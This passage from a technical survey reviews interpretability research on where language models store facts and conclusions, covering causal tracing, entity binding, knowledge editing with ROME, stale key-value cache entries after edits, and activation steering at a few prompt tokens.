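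The relative contributions of MLPs and attention vary more. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, attention in the earliest layers contributes more than the MLPs. The diffusion study also found an early attention effect in Qwen and Dream, but in that study the MLPs still contributed more.

*Too Late to Recall* examined LLaVA-style models, which add image input to an existing language model. When the subject came from a picture, the early site was inactive and only the site at the last token was active, even though the underlying language model used both for text. An early edit that works at the written name "Eiffel Tower" may therefore not work at the token positions of a photograph of the tower.

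In models whose layers each contain many alternative MLPs, called experts, causal tracing can narrow down which experts matter. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) singled out one expert in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. A layer that late fits a role in the final readout better than a role in gathering facts at the subject token.

### Finding the right entity

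So far each prompt has had one subject. If a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the model also has to keep track of which country goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that it marks both members of a pair with a shared binding ID. The state at "France" then contains roughly the sum of two vectors, one for the country and one for the first pair:

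state at attribute = f(France) + b(first pair)

When asked about Alice, the model retrieves the attribute with the same ID as her name. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model by replacing the states at one country's position with states for a different country from another text. The model then answered that the first country's resident lived in the new country, and its answer about the other person did not change. An edit to an attribute therefore affects only the answers to questions about its entity.

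They could also change the pairing without changing the names or countries. They estimated the average difference between the two binding IDs and used it to swap the IDs at the countries, at the names, or at both.

| IDs swapped | Accuracy on the first person | Accuracy on the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| At the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| At the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| At both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

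Accuracy stayed at 0.97 or higher when random vectors replaced the differences. Copying a state from another text into a single position can therefore bring along the wrong ID. If "Italy" was in the second pair of the other text, putting its state in place of the state at "France" may attach Italy to Bob.

Feng and Steinhardt held the states at the other people and countries fixed, so their results show what the edited position stores, but not how an ordinary edit there would spread through the rest of the text. They found that the token after a name also carried its binding information, so they had to edit both. An edit at the name alone could leave the old binding ID at the next token.

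### Pointers and addresses

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the lookup. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and the prompt asks what one of them believes a container holds. Prakash and colleagues found that the model gives characters, containers and drinks order labels, in effect "first" and "second". It copies the labels of the character and container to both the position of their drink and the end of the prompt.

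The copy at the drink's position is an address that helps form the key, and the copy at the end of the prompt is a pointer that helps form the query. When the query matches the key, attention retrieves other information stored at the drink's position, which Prakash and colleagues call the payload. The model does this twice, first to retrieve the drink's order label and then to retrieve the drink using that label.

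Prakash and colleagues copied hidden states from a different version of each story into the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The next table shows where these changes had the predicted effect. Most of the results come from 80 stories whose questions the model had answered correctly.

| Information changed | Position | Layers where it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Order labels of character and object | Their names in the story | 20–34, with the drink positions held fixed |
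| Order labels stored with the drinks | Both drinks | 33–38 |
| Which drink to retrieve | Last prompt token | 34–52 |
| The retrieved drink | Last prompt token | After 56 |

The third row gives the clearest evidence of a pointer. In an example where the original answer is "coffee" and the other version's answer is "tea", copying the last token's state between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", the answer to neither. The copied state must have encoded which drink to retrieve, because a state that held the answer itself would have produced "tea".

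The latest layer at which an edit works can therefore differ for different information at the same position. The labels stored with the drinks mattered only up to about layer 38, but the model didn't retrieve the drink itself until layers 52 to 56. At layer 45, an edit that changes "coffee" to "tea" at its position should still work, but an edit to its order label would probably be too late.

The first row shows that an edit can also fail after reaching everything it needs to reach. When the drink positions are not held fixed, changing the labels at the names changes both the address and the pointer. The two still match, so the model retrieves the same drink as before.

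Editing only the earlier tokens or only the later ones can also fail. Some stories include a sentence about whether one character can see the other. Prakash and colleagues copied this sentence's states from a version where the character could see the other to a version where the character could not. In layers 10 to 23, this changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. In layers 24 to 31, changing only the sentence's states had no effect, and neither did changing only those of the question and answer tokens, but changing both sets together changed the answer. By those layers, the later tokens apparently held a pointer to the old address.

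These stories have only two characters, but Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. With 20 groups of three related items, lookup by order worked well at the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. The models also found answers by matching the name in the question to its partner and by following a direct pointer to the answer word. An edit to order information alone may therefore change the answer in a short list but fail in a long one.

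### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to change a model's weights. Their method, ROME, first searches for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when substituted for an MLP's output at the last token of the subject's name. It then changes that MLP's weights so that the MLP outputs this vector for that name. The first step is a hidden-state edit at the subject token, so the dispute over ROME is also relevant to such edits.

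In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they compared the tracing effect in a layer with how well ROME could replace the fact by editing that layer. If tracing located the fact, edits should work better where the tracing effect is larger. In layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The usual methods edit successfully in layers 4 to 9, but many facts had their largest tracing effects outside that range.

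The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation, even when they designed the task to resemble causal tracing by adding noise to the name and training the model to give the right answer anyway.

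One reply, which Hase and colleagues make themselves, is that tracing shows which states carry a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change can override it. Hase and colleagues object to the use of tracing to choose the layer, but they credit it with identifying the last token of the name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They add that a fact-by-fact analysis would give stronger evidence about the choice of token than averages do.

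Another reply is that a fact has no single location. Meng and colleagues had already suggested that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. Geva and colleagues found relevant information spread over many early MLPs and in the attention heads. When attention supplied the answer, a head whose weights already linked the subject to that answer was involved in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J.

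ROME still worked at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28 layers, well above the range where the last token normally takes in the subject, which also complicates the idea that an edit must arrive by a certain layer. A vector optimized to produce the desired answer can apparently still affect the output through the attention heads in the remaining layers, while a natural hidden state copied into the same place might not. However, ROME's altered weights apply at every position, so part of its effect at layer 25 could come from other tokens in the prompt.

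### When the old fact comes back

An edit that works on its own prompt may fail when the surrounding text changes. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. In their example, they edited a model's weights to change the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump's name, but when they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the prompt, the model completed it with Biden's name.

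When a Wikipedia summary of the old answer preceded the prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reverted to that answer in 55% of cases after an edit with ROME and 73% after an edit with AlphaEdit, a newer method. Xie and colleagues selected test cases that showed this reversion, so these rates don't indicate how common it is in general.

To locate the cause, they copied hidden states from the run with the extra text into the run without it. Copying early-layer states at the subject's last token made the new answer less likely. The new answer still ranked above the old one, so the extra text seemed to weaken the new fact there without restoring the old one. Copying late-layer states at the last prompt token made the old answer more likely than the new one.

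Certain attention heads in those late layers were bringing in the old answer. When Xie and colleagues switched off the heads that promoted it most, the old answer's probability in the ROME-edited Llama model fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and the new answer's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. The old answer was still more likely, so these heads were only part of the cause. Two Qwen2.5 models showed the same pattern.

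Xie and colleagues argue that the heads' output matrices encode the original knowledge. Their tests don't rule out the simpler explanation that the heads copy the old answer from the prompt, because all three kinds of added text mention it. Either explanation would be a problem for a hidden-state edit at "Tower", because the edit doesn't change the late heads' weights or stop those heads from attending to any mention of Paris elsewhere in the prompt.

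## Edits made after later tokens have stored a conclusion

The hidden-state edits in the previous section were made while the model was still processing the prompt, so they could affect later tokens. An experimenter could instead wait until prefill has finished, then replace the cached keys and values at the Colosseum's name with those for the Louvre. By then, the tokens after the name have already attended to the original, and their own cached entries may hold information about Rome. Generated tokens can attend to these stale entries as well as to the edited name.

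The two kinds of edit already differ within a single attention head. If the attention weights stay fixed, an edit at position p changes the head's output at a generated token by

a_p Δv_p + Σ_j a_j Δv_j

where j runs over the prompt tokens after p. An edit during prefill can contribute to the whole expression. An edit to the finished cache contributes only a_p Δv_p, because it leaves the later prompt tokens' values as they were. Suppose the edited position has a weight of 0.01, eight later tokens have weights of 0.05 each, and an edit during prefill would change all nine values equally. The edit to the finished cache then delivers 0.01 out of 0.41, or about 2% of the change.

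### An order that has already shipped

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, measured this difference on prompts for customer-service assistants. One prompt has a rule that the assistant may cancel an order only if its status is pending. The status, which Li calls the field, is "pending", so the right action is to cancel. The field then changes to "shipped", and the right action becomes to deny the request. Li compared four versions of the cache:

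| Cache | Entries at the field | Entries after the field | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | pending | computed with "pending" | 0 |
| Field only | shipped | computed with "pending" | about 0 |
| Field and everything after it | shipped | computed with "shipped" | 1.0 |
| Clean prefill | shipped | computed with "shipped" | 1 |

Recovery is the fraction of the change in the decision between the stale and clean caches that a version reproduces. With only the field refreshed, it was −0.028 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.005 on Gemma-2-9B, so the models still acted as if the order were pending. The 1.0 in the third row is guaranteed because the causal mask prevents earlier tokens from depending on the field, so recomputing the field and everything after it gives the same cache as a clean prefill.

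Li's conclusion that the field's own keys and values account for less than 1% of the decision is too strong as a general statement. Refreshing the field alone recovered 0.137 on Mistral-7B and 0.55 on Llama-3.1-70B, where the field was inside a separately cached user profile.

### What the later tokens hold

The later tokens might just hold copies of the word "pending". To test this, Li kept the field the same and changed one word of the rule, the account role for which the assistant must refuse a refund and pass the case to a human. The customer is a verified administrator in both versions, but only one version of the rule names that role, so the right action differs.

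Copying the cached entries for the tokens after the changed word from one version into the other carried over the whole decision, with a recovery of 0.998 to 1.009 in three models. Copying only the entry at the changed word carried over almost nothing (−0.007 to +0.007). The customer's role was the same in both versions, so the later tokens' effect can't come from copies of it.

The later tokens probably held the result of comparing the rule's word with the field, rather than just a copy of the word for the final token to compare. A linear probe on these tokens could identify the right action in a design where neither the customer's role nor the rule's word determined it alone. Such a probe takes a weighted sum, which generally can't detect whether two separately stored words match.

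Li also averaged the difference between the two conclusions over several scenarios and applied that direction to a scenario left out of the average. This recovered 22–23% of the decision in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1% for a random direction, so some of what the later tokens store is common to scenarios with different wording. The effect was smaller in Gemma-2-9B (10%) and Mistral-7B (7%), and near zero in Qwen3-8B.

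A stored conclusion can also override a correct field. Li kept the field and everything before it unchanged, but replaced the later entries with ones from a run that had reached the opposite conclusion. The decision followed the replacement entries, with a recovery of 0.98 to 1.02.

*Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* removes the source entry instead of editing it. In a typical history, one entry marks register S as online, and a later one records only that register M mirrors S. After prefill, the experimenters dropped the entry about S from the cache and asked about M. They repeated this with S offline. In 99 pairs on Qwen3-8B, the answer changed with the dropped value, always in the right direction.

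Qwen3-8B recovered a stored state well when it had two possible values, but accuracy fell towards chance with four or eight, and the model never recovered a three-digit number. Accuracy also depended on the wording of the later entry. When that entry said that an alert flag "was made consistent with" a check result, the model gave the right state 94% of the time. With "was written from", it was right 52% of the time, which is about chance, although a linear probe could still read the state at the later entry.

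### Full stops, line breaks and ordinary words

Li tested how widely a conclusion is spread across later tokens by copying clean states into the eight later positions with the largest individual effects. Li then compared the result with that of copying clean states into eight random later positions.

| Model | Recovery from the eight strongest | Recovery from eight random positions |
|---|---|---|
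| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 0.53 |

In the first three models, a few positions carried most of the decision. In Gemma-2 and Mistral, eight random positions carried about half of it, so the decision was much less concentrated. Li tested those two models on a different task, in which they chose between "cancel" and "deny" instead of writing a tool call, which may explain some of the difference.

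In one representative prompt of about 958 tokens, the strongest positions included the punctuation at the end of the rule and the instruction just before the answer. A full stop is a plausible place to store a conclusion because it is the first position that can attend to the complete rule, just as the last token of a name is the first that can attend to the whole name. Li also cites earlier work in which a model stored a planned rhyme at a line break.

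Other evidence on punctuation is mixed. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-2 could still answer questions when the researchers zeroed almost all states in its later layers but kept those at full stops and question marks. Zeroing only the states at those marks ruined its performance. In a DeepSeek model, punctuation was both sufficient and necessary only in the first layer, and in a Gemma model it was never both. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that deleting punctuation and common function words from the text consistently lowered performance. This is weaker evidence about storage because the deletions also change what the text says.

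A model may store a conclusion at punctuation tokens, but an experimenter can't assume that it does so in a given prompt. In the document edits in *Contiguity, Not Importance*, most of the useful effect came from ordinary content words, and recomputing the structural tokens nearest the edit recovered at most 13% of the margin.

### Hiding the old record

If later tokens hold everything the answer needs, blocking attention to the original record should make little difference. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Positions Are Not Facts*. After prefill, they masked all attention to an old record while the model processed the question and generated its answer, leaving the later tokens' states unchanged.

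In one task, a record gives a duration as 12 hours, and a later record changes the number to 18 and refers back to the first record for the unit. Hiding the first record raised the margin of the new answer over the old one by 7 to 23 nats in all eight models, compared with hiding the same number of irrelevant tokens, but six of the eight gave fewer complete answers. Some left out the unit or gave the wrong one, while the two Gemma 4 models mostly gave the right quantity but then kept writing.

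When Zhou and colleagues hid only the old number and left "hours" visible, every model gave complete answers to all 60 questions. So the models that lost the unit had still been reading it from the old record, even though a later record referred to it.

A second experiment used questions that need several facts. In one history, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, while Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. A later record names Stanton as the creator instead. The model should now answer Pixar when asked who employs the creator of Abe Sapien, but it should still answer Dark Horse Comics when the question is about the earlier records.

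The researchers first hid the old creator record. They then recomputed the later states with that record still hidden and every token at its original position. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over 600 cases.

| Model | Question about | Nothing hidden | Old record hidden | Hidden, and later states rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | the past | 88.2 | 74.0 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | the past | 85.8 | 80.2 | 60.3 |
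| Qwen3-32B | the past | 97.0 | 82.3 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | the present | 82.5 | 86.3 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | the present | 46.0 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | the present | 82.0 | 84.2 | 95.7 |

Hiding the record lowered scores on questions about the past by 6 to 15 points. Rebuilding the later states lowered them by another 20 to 41 points, so those states had kept much of the link between Abe Sapien and Mignola. The same states interfered with questions about the present, at least in the two Qwen models, whose scores rose by 7 and 12 points after the rebuild. Llama's smaller gain could be due to chance.

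When Zhou and colleagues removed the hidden entries and closed the gap without recomputing anything, accuracy on the past changed by −0.2 to +1.2 points, so moving tokens doesn't explain the loss.

Zhou and colleagues also replaced only some of the later states with rebuilt ones. On Qwen3-32B, replacing the 10% that differed most lowered accuracy on the past from 82.3% to 80.8%, and replacing the 30% that differed most lowered it to 68.7%. Replacing the first 30% after the old record didn't lower it at all. The link seems to have been spread over many positions, unlike the decisions that Li could mostly transfer with eight tokens. However, the states that differed most may not be the ones with the largest effect on the answer.

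### Copying a value or deriving a conclusion

The difference between copying a value and deriving a conclusion explains much of the disagreement between Li's results, which seem to show that models don't use the source, and the lost units, which show that they do. In Li's tests, refreshing only the field recovered 0.25 to 0.63 of the answer when the question asked for a stored attribute, but about 0 when the answer required two lookup steps.

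*Contiguity, Not Importance* makes the cleanest comparison, with matched questions in contexts of about 5,000 tokens. In the direct version, the edit changes the value that answers the question. In the derived version, it changes a subject's alias, say from A to B, and an unchanged table later in the context gives a value for each alias. The answer is the value listed for the subject's alias.

Refreshing the edited words and recomputing 32 random later positions recovered 98–100% of the margin on direct questions in all three models tested, but at most 8% on derived ones. The cache contained the new alias and both rows of the table, so the information needed for the right answer was available. A likely explanation is that the model had marked the row for A as the subject's row during prefill, much like the addresses that Prakash and colleagues found in their stories. The final token would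 then attend directly to the old row.

Zhou and colleagues' findings largely fit this distinction. The model can give the unit by copying a value, and hiding the source of that value removed this ability. Identifying the employer of a past creator takes two steps. Hiding the first step left most of that ability intact, but rebuilding the later states did not.

Another experiment in the same paper fits this pattern less well. Llama-3.1-70B received a zone, a note giving the route correctly derived from it, and then a new zone that called for a different route. With everything visible, the model gave the new route in only 18 of 50 cases. Hiding the old zone raised this to 46, and hiding the old note as well raised it to 50. The old zone itself was therefore still causing most of the errors, even though the note already stated the route derived from it.

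Li's largest exception, the recovery of 0.55 from the field alone, also came from Llama-3.1-70B, which may return to the source more than smaller models do. Two tasks aren't enough to settle this. The four other models in the larger-model version of the route test give no evidence either way, because they got every current answer right whatever the researchers hid.

### How the mismatch fades with distance

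Stale states differ most from freshly computed ones at the tokens right after an edit. *PatchKV* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changed a passage in the middle of long prompts and compared the old cached values for the unchanged text after it with values from a clean prefill. In Qwen3-32B, GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, the median cosine similarity rose from 0.68–0.75 next to the edit to 0.97–0.99 at the far end.

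The edits could change the length of the passage, which also shifts the rotary encoding of every later key. After the researchers corrected for the shift, key similarity was 0.90–0.94 near the edit and 0.994–0.997 at the far end. Correcting the rotation therefore doesn't update a stale key's content, which still comes from the old passage.

A high similarity doesn't guarantee a small effect. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.98 still differ by about 20% of that length, and that difference could include a stored conclusion. The measurement is also a median, so large changes at a few full stops would hardly affect it.

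Yang and colleagues found that some distant states did matter. When they replaced the states near the edit with exact ones, the models reproduced the clean run's continuation in 81–87% of cases. Also replacing a small number of distant blocks that received the most attention raised this to 95–97%. Replacing the same number of random blocks instead, or more blocks near the edit, gave no consistent gain.

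In several tests that replaced part of the context with a shorter summary, keeping most of the old states even gave better answers than recomputing everything after the summary. On one set of questions with GLM-4-9B, the score was 9 points higher. Yang and colleagues suggest that the old states had kept details that the summary left out, which resembles the result on questions about the past.

### Recomputing, correcting or re-reading

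If the answer depends on a conclusion that later tokens have already stored, changing the field isn't enough. Li compared several repairs on eight tasks with Qwen3-8B, answering without step-by-step reasoning:

| Method | Probability of the right decision | Share of the prompt computed again |
|---|---|---|
| Process the whole prompt again | 1.00 | 100% |
| Move the field to the end of the prompt | 1.00 | 5.2% |
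| Refresh the field and append a correction | 1.00 | 12.6% |
| Append a correction only | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| Recompute the states whose keys and values changed most | 0.13 | 14.5% |
| Refresh the field only | 0.00 | 0.6% |

Moving the field near the end of the prompt saves compute because few tokens then come after it, but this requires knowing in advance which parts of the prompt will change.

Recomputing only some of the later tokens can be fast and effective if they are the right ones. In *Contiguity, Not Importance*, recomputing the 32 tokens directly after the edit recovered 94–101% of the margin on derived questions. On Llama-3.1-8B with a 4,096-token context, this took 28 milliseconds, versus 383 for a full prefill. Across all the models and context lengths timed, it was 13 to 21 times faster than a full prefill.

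The method depends on the table being next to the edit. When the researchers moved the table 250 tokens away, the same window recovered only 1–9%. Recomputing a window at the table's new location recovered 90% on Qwen3-8B, but 64% on Mistral and 43% on Llama. The tokens between the edit and the table were still stale, which may partly explain the incomplete recovery, but the researchers did not test this.

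Stale neighbours also limit how far Li's eight-token test applies to repair. Li copied states from a clean run, which a real system wouldn't have. In *Contiguity, Not Importance*, copying states at eight high-effect positions recovered 92–97% of the margin, while recomputing states at the same positions recovered 21% on Llama and about 1% on the other two models. A recomputed state attends to the stale entries around it, so it picks up the old conclusion again. Recomputing a continuous window avoids this because the model rebuilds each token's state from states it has just corrected.

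Inserting states copied from a clean run can work less well than recomputing them in the existing cache. Peng, Tang and Jia (2026), in *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?*, studied systems that process retrieved passages separately and then join their caches. They repaired only the passage containing the answer. In all seven combinations of model and dataset they tested, recomputing that passage inside the joined cache preserved 13 to 38 percentage points more of the correct answers than inserting its states from a full prefill.

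In those caches, the other passages lack context from one another but don't contain an outdated fact, so recomputing the answer passage fits it to the surrounding states without restoring an old conclusion. The inserted states fit worse because the model had computed them from full-prefill versions of the earlier passages, and most of those passages have different keys and values in the joined cache.

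For longer contexts, Yang and colleagues recompute a stretch of tokens after the edit, plus a few distant tokens that receive a lot of attention. They predict the length of the stretch from earlier examples. This was 2.5 to 3.9 times as fast as recomputing everything after the edit. *KVEraser* (2026) leaves the later states unchanged and replaces a deleted passage with learned states that counteract its influence. It worked almost perfectly in controlled tests but fell short of full recomputation on question answering and tool selection.

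Appending a correction adds new text after the old cache, which stays in place. The added tokens have their own keys and values close to the answer, so this is no longer a hidden-state edit. In Li's tests, restating the new value worked about as well as saying that it overrode the old one. Telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and reevaluate the case lowered the probability of the right decision to 0.81. *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* also reports that the model followed an explicit later update in 96 of 96 cases. But the new zone in the route test was also a later update, and Llama-3.1-70B usually still gave the old route. A correction is probably safer if it states the new conclusion as well as the new fact.

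A model can also correct its answer by reasoning step by step before it decides. When only the field was refreshed, Qwen3-8B decided correctly every time it reasoned first and never when it answered directly. Each reasoning token adds a new query that can attend to the edited field. Once the model has written the new value, later tokens can also read it from the generated text, so part of the recovery comes through that text.

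The reasoning can also take more tokens. In one recorded example, the model used 926 with the refreshed field, compared with 249 after a clean prefill. The reasoning also works only if the model rereads the field. On Llama-3.1-8B, appending a correction was more reliable than refreshing the field and relying on the model to find the change.

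## Edits at the final prompt token and how long they last

The last prompt token is the only prompt position whose prediction the model uses. That prediction becomes the first token of the answer, so an edit at this position can change that token directly. Every later token can still attend to the altered keys and values.

The final prompt token avoids two problems that weaken edits elsewhere. No prompt tokens come after it, so none can hold a conclusion from before the edit. It is also the prompt token closest to the answer, so in a layer with a 1,024-token window, the first 1,023 tokens of the answer can attend to it directly. Chat models usually end every prompt with the same formatting, such as a line break after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so an experimenter can find the position without reading the prompt.

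Suppose an experimenter adds a vector for "Paris" at the last token of a prompt about the Colosseum. If the prompt asks only for the city, the edit can change the answer immediately. If the prompt asks for a description that starts with "The" with or without the edit, the first word stays the same. Any effect on the fiftieth word must then come from the keys and values cached at the edited token, either directly or through an earlier word that they changed.

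### Early experiments

Two papers from 2023 showed that the hidden state at the final prompt token can encode a task. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson took a prompt with several worked examples and copied the hidden state at its last token into a prompt with no examples, and the model then performed the task on a new input. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd and colleagues built a similar vector from the average outputs of a few attention heads and added it at the last token of other prompts. Most of these tasks had very short answers, so the results provide little evidence about how long an edit lasts.

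In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of an edit a few words further ahead. They ran GPT-J on text such as "Madison Square Garden is located in" and copied the state at "in" into the last token of an unrelated prompt. They then supplied the original next word, "New", and checked whether the model predicted "York" next. The edit was now one position back, so the model could use it only through the cache.

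With a ten-token prompt trained to bring out this information, the model's top prediction was right about 48% of the time at the best layer, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that guesses from the preceding word alone. Accuracy was 95% in the group where the model was most confident and 26% in the group where it was least confident. Because the prompt was trained, these figures show what a single state can pass on under favourable conditions, and ordinary prompts recovered less.

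### Steering one token or five

Zhu and Zhu tested how much of steering's effect remains when they steer only the first few tokens, a method they call Prefix Steering. The one-token version edits only the last prompt token, and the five-token version also edits the first four generated tokens. Full steering starts at the same token and continues to the end of the answer.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. On each of five tasks, they measured control (how often the answer showed the intended behaviour) and capability (accuracy on a standard test). Another language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, judged control.

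| Task | Intended behaviour | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Gives no real help with a harmful request | MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) |
| Sentiment | Replies in a clearly positive way | MMLU-Pro |
| Politeness | Replies courteously | MMLU-Pro |
| Boxed answer | Ends a maths solution with the answer in a LaTeX box | MATH-500 (maths problems) |
| Plain answer | Ends a maths solution with the answer in plain text | MATH-500 |

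Zhu and Zhu computed each steering vector as the difference between mean hidden states at the last prompt token. For the two formats, they compared the same maths problems with and without a formatting instruction. They tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of a hidden state, then chose the layer and strength that gave the most control on 50 examples while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability.

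Editing one or five tokens often kept much of full steering's control and preserved more capability. Editing five tokens generally gave stronger control than editing one but reduced capability somewhat, and full steering sometimes gave stronger control still. On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu also tried steering that weakened over time or adjusted its strength at every token. These methods gave more control in several settings, but none consistently beat the short edits on both control and capability.

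Each strength tested was ten times the one before, so the best values for full steering and for the short edits may both lie between tested strengths. A finer search could widen or narrow the gap.

Asking for the behaviour in the prompt worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, but steering was better for safety and plain answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that prompting did worse on plain answers because the models tend to box mathematical answers by default.

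The formatting tasks are the best evidence that a short edit can have a lasting effect. The judge counted a success only if the required format appeared in the final line, after the reasoning, and a solution could run to 4,096 tokens. A short edit at the start still guided how the model wrote that line.

### Vectors trained for a few prompt tokens

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors for use at a few prompt tokens. They learned each vector's direction and strength together, then added the vector only during prefill. The model had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer to an unrelated instruction.

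GPT-4o-mini gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score pulls it down sharply. The next table compares edited positions over ten concepts per model, with the overall score first and the concept score in brackets.

| Edited positions | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
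|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt and answer | 0.65 (0.97) | 0.86 (1.17) | 0.93 (1.27) |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 (1.12) | 0.71 (1.41) | 0.88 (1.58) |
| First two prompt tokens | 0.65 (0.69) | 0.78 (0.90) | 0.91 (1.00) |
| Last two | 0.68 (0.82) | 0.71 (0.94) | 1.11 (1.28) |
| First and last | 0.67 (0.79) | 0.91 (1.12) | 1.10 (1.24) |
| First two and last two | 0.70 (0.82) | 0.92 (1.14) | 1.16 (1.33) |
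| First four and last four | 0.69 (0.85) | 0.89 (1.09) | 1.13 (1.30) |

Editing the whole prompt brought in the concept most strongly but damaged the rest of the answer. Editing the first two and last two tokens gave the best overall score in all three models. Editing only the last two tokens gave higher concept scores than editing only the first two in every model, although editing the first two gave a better overall score on Gemma2-9B.

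Each number is the best result from a search over training settings, and Bao and colleagues picked the overall and concept scores separately. The prompts averaged only 13 to 21 tokens, so four edited tokens made up between a fifth and a third of an average prompt.

The advantage over steering every token was much larger on arithmetic. Bao and colleagues gave the steered models word problems from tinyGSM8K, a small version of a standard arithmetic test, and measured the percentage they answered correctly.

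| Method | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Concept requested in the prompt | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Four prompt tokens steered | 50.5 | 68.4 | 78.2 |
| Every token steered | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 |

Steering every token almost destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic, while editing four prompt tokens lowered their accuracy by 19 to 29 percentage points. After the prompt edits, the models computed each step of the solution without further edits, but they could still attend to the four edited positions.

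### Whether ordinary vectors work at a few tokens

Bao and colleagues state that an experimenter can't simply take a vector made for steering every token and add it at a few prompt tokens, because the best directions for the two uses differ and the vector would need a new strength. Yet Zhu and Zhu got good control by adding ordinary difference vectors at a single token.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Zhu and Zhu chose a new strength for the short edit, which is one of the things Bao and colleagues say a conversion requires. Zhu and Zhu also computed their vectors at the last prompt token, where they would later add them, whereas a vector trained on whole sequences has to work at every position. And a direction doesn't have to be the best possible one to change whether a model refuses.

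The tasks also differ. A model may well refuse, answer politely or box a result without any steering, so the edit only has to make one familiar option more likely. To make the model mention a bridge in an unrelated answer, the edit has to supply specific content that the prompt gives no reason to include. On AxBench, the larger benchmark from which Bao and colleagues took their concepts, ordinary difference vectors scored 0.297 on Gemma2-2B and 0.322 on Gemma2-9B, even when added at every token. Vectors that Bao and colleagues trained for every token scored 0.736 and 0.821.

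Ordinary vectors therefore do badly on that benchmark wherever they are added, so a poor score at a few tokens would not show that position was the cause. A fairer test would use behaviours that an ordinary vector can control when added at every token, then add both kinds of vector at the last prompt token, with strength tuned separately for each. Without such a test, Zhu and Zhu's results are enough to reject a general rule that ordinary vectors fail at the last prompt token, but they don't show that these vectors can introduce arbitrary content.

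### Long prompts and dilution

The arithmetic prompts averaged about 1,000 tokens, so they were also a test of whether editing four positions still works in a long prompt. The next table compares the overall steering scores on these prompts with those on AxBench's ordinary instructions.

| Prompts | Edited positions | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Every token | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
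| AxBench | Four prompt tokens | 0.76 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| About 1,000 tokens | Every token | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| About 1,000 tokens | Four prompt tokens | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.04 |

On long prompts, the four-token edit lost about half its score on the two Gemma models and fell behind steering every token, but it lost almost nothing on Qwen. Bao and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to the larger model's ability to bring in the concept while still writing well, whereas steering every token harmed the quality of its answers. The long-prompt tests also used a different kind of task and a smaller set of 50 concepts, so length may not explain the whole drop on Gemma.

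Dilution is a likely reason, though. If an attention head spread its weight evenly, four edited tokens would get 24% of it in a 17-token prompt and 0.4% in a 1,000-token prompt. Steering every token avoids this, because every position the head can attend to carries the vector. Real heads don't spread their weight evenly, and a head that attends mainly to the last prompt token could keep using the edit however long the text is.

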